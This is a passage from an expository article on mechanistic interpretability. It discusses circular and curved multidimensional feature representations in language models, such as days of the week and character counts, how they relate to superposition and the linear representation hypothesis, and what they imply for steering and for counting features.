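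The character count also comes from several heads. Each head in the first layer estimates the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the outputs add up to a curve. Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers raised this to 0.97.

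The researchers used this account to predict how to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in a common format for changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction, even though it did not make the line longer. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most had a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect mostly came from code. The test supports their account of what the heads attend to, but it provides little evidence about the shape of the curve.

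### Other ordered quantities

Gurnee and colleagues reproduce plots by Modell and colleagues in which colours, dates and the years of the 20th century form similar curves. In three dimensions, these curves resemble the seam of a baseball. A curve on a sphere takes this shape when it has to keep neighbouring points close and all other points apart. Gurnee and colleagues also cite studies that found numbers arranged in a helix, which models can use for addition. The vectors that GPT-2 learned for token positions form a helix too.

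Models don't always use such a shape. Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 arranges the numbers from 0 to 100 in a U, but that this arrangement played no causal role in the number comparisons they studied.

Beliefs can also require several dimensions. If a text comes from a process with three hidden states, a reader's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities. These add up to one, so two numbers are enough to specify the belief, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process with hidden states, and its activations contained the fractal pattern of probabilities they had predicted. Engels and colleagues call this a clear example of a multidimensional feature, but in a toy setting. They looked for something similar in GPT-2 and found that two groups of latents, for "such" and "B", showed some clustering by the next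 token. This is slight evidence that language models represent beliefs in the same way.

### Does the order fall outside superposition?

Jake Mendel, whom Engels and colleagues cite, argues that the superposition hypothesis does not explain ordered geometry among features. In the usual version, feature directions overlap only because there are more features than dimensions, and it does not matter which features overlap as long as the errors stay small.

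Suppose someone describes a layer by listing every feature with its meaning and the texts on which it is active, and adds only that the feature directions are nearly orthogonal. A person who rebuilt the layer from this description could put Tuesday as close to Friday as to Monday. The rebuilt layer would have the right features, but later layers that relied on the order of the days would no longer work. Including the table of directions would solve this, but Mendel doesn't count a table of numbers that nobody understands as an explanation. The same argument applies to large dictionaries, where latents with related meanings lie close together.

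This is a strong objection to the claim that overlaps are only noise, but a weaker one to superposition itself. Prieto and colleagues' formal definition allows the overlaps to have a pattern, and their toy models produced clusters and circles from correlations in the data. Correlations might therefore explain why the pattern arises, but we would still need to explain how later layers use it.

Whether a circle contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined. Elhage and colleagues had defined a linear representation as one in which each feature has its own direction. They referred readers to an appendix on multidimensional features but never published it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author, wrote that this definition had combined two separate claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they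 behave linearly, so the model combines features by adding their vectors and makes a feature stronger by lengthening its vector. Olah considers the second claim much more important and thinks most interpretability work could adapt easily if the first were false.

In Olah's description, each point on a feature manifold defines a ray from the origin. Moving along the ray changes the feature's strength, and moving to another ray changes its meaning. The cone that Engels and colleagues found for the days of the week has this form. Each ray is an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so the manifold is a continuous collection of such features. No ray is special, so the collection has no definite number of features. Olah suggests treating it as a single multidimensional feature if the points between known values also have the right meaning, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday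 and Wednesday.

Engels and colleagues accept most of this. They agree that their circles are linear, in the sense that each lies in a small linear subspace, but deny that the subspace has only one dimension. Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They found the latents first, and say they probably couldn't have understood the mechanism without them. But the latents break one curve into many pieces with many connections, and Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of understanding these a "complexity tax".

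### How common are they?

The search in Mistral 7B is the best evidence that nearly all features are one-dimensional and that circles are a minor exception. It produced about 2,700 groups of latents, and Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of them by eye. Apart from the groups for days and months, they found none that were both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

The search could easily have missed other multidimensional features. It examined flat projections of the first few principal components, which show circles clearly but make shapes that need four or more dimensions hard to recognise. The results also depended on the autoencoder and the rule for grouping its latents. A low similarity threshold merged all the latents into one group, while a high one left each latent in its own group. Engels and colleagues say they don't know whether there are few such features or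 whether they failed to find or interpret the rest. In GPT-2, for instance, eight groups scored higher than the one for the days of the week.

The curve for character counts shows how a search for features can miss one. Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress with probes because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They recognised the curve only after tracing how latents contributed to a particular prediction. They could then map it because they knew which quantity it represented and could label every token with the right count, which nobody can do for a quantity they haven't thought of.

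### Steering

The two descriptions suggest different ways of steering a model. If Monday and Wednesday were separate one-number features with orthogonal directions, adding Wednesday's vector to an activation for Monday would make both days active. If the seven days are instead evenly spaced on a circle, the sum of the two vectors points at Tuesday and is 1.25 times as long as either. To change Monday into Wednesday, a researcher has to remove Monday's vector and add Wednesday's. Engels and colleagues did this when they moved the point.

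The ray description also predicts this result if it includes the overlaps. Seven readouts at the angles of the seven days, applied to the sum, would give 1.25 for Tuesday and 0.78 each for Monday and Wednesday. These readouts would also divide the plane into seven slices by angle, so the finding that Mistral reads the day from the angle doesn't show that the circle is continuous. A better test would steer the model to a point between two days and check whether it behaves as though the time were late on the first day or early on the second.

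Steering in a straight line is riskier on a curve with several bends. In the four-dimensional example, the midpoint between the vectors for 20 and 50 characters has a dot product of 0.83 with each of them, but −0.10 with the vector for 35. A researcher who steered to this midpoint would expect a count of 35 but get a vector that resembles those for 20 and 50. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by substituting in the average vector for the count they wanted, which keeps the activation on the curve.

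### Counting

The number of features in a layer depends on how one counts a manifold. For example, a plane can represent the day of the week. If each day is an on-off feature and only one is active at a time, the plane holds seven features. Their directions overlap, but a ReLU with a suitable constant and scale can recover all seven values exactly. This is superposition by the formal definition, with a packing degree of 3.5. If the day is instead one feature with two coordinates, it needs both of the plane's dimensions, so there is no superposition. If every direction counts as a separate feature, the plane holds infinitely many.

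A sparse autoencoder can't determine how many features a multidimensional representation contains. Engels and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from a single circle. With two latents, both had to be active on every point, while with ten, the latents spread out around the circle and only some were active on each point. Neither set of directions was more natural than the other. Similarly, the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be counted as one feature on a curve, ten latents in six dimensions or 150 separate values.

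This weakens one of the simplest arguments for superposition, that a dictionary has more working latents than the layer has dimensions. Some of those latents may be pieces of manifolds, which wouldn't each need their own dimension. A stricter count would add up the dimensions each manifold spans and compare the total with m. The days of the week would then count as two dimensions, or three if their strength is included, however many latents an autoencoder used for them.
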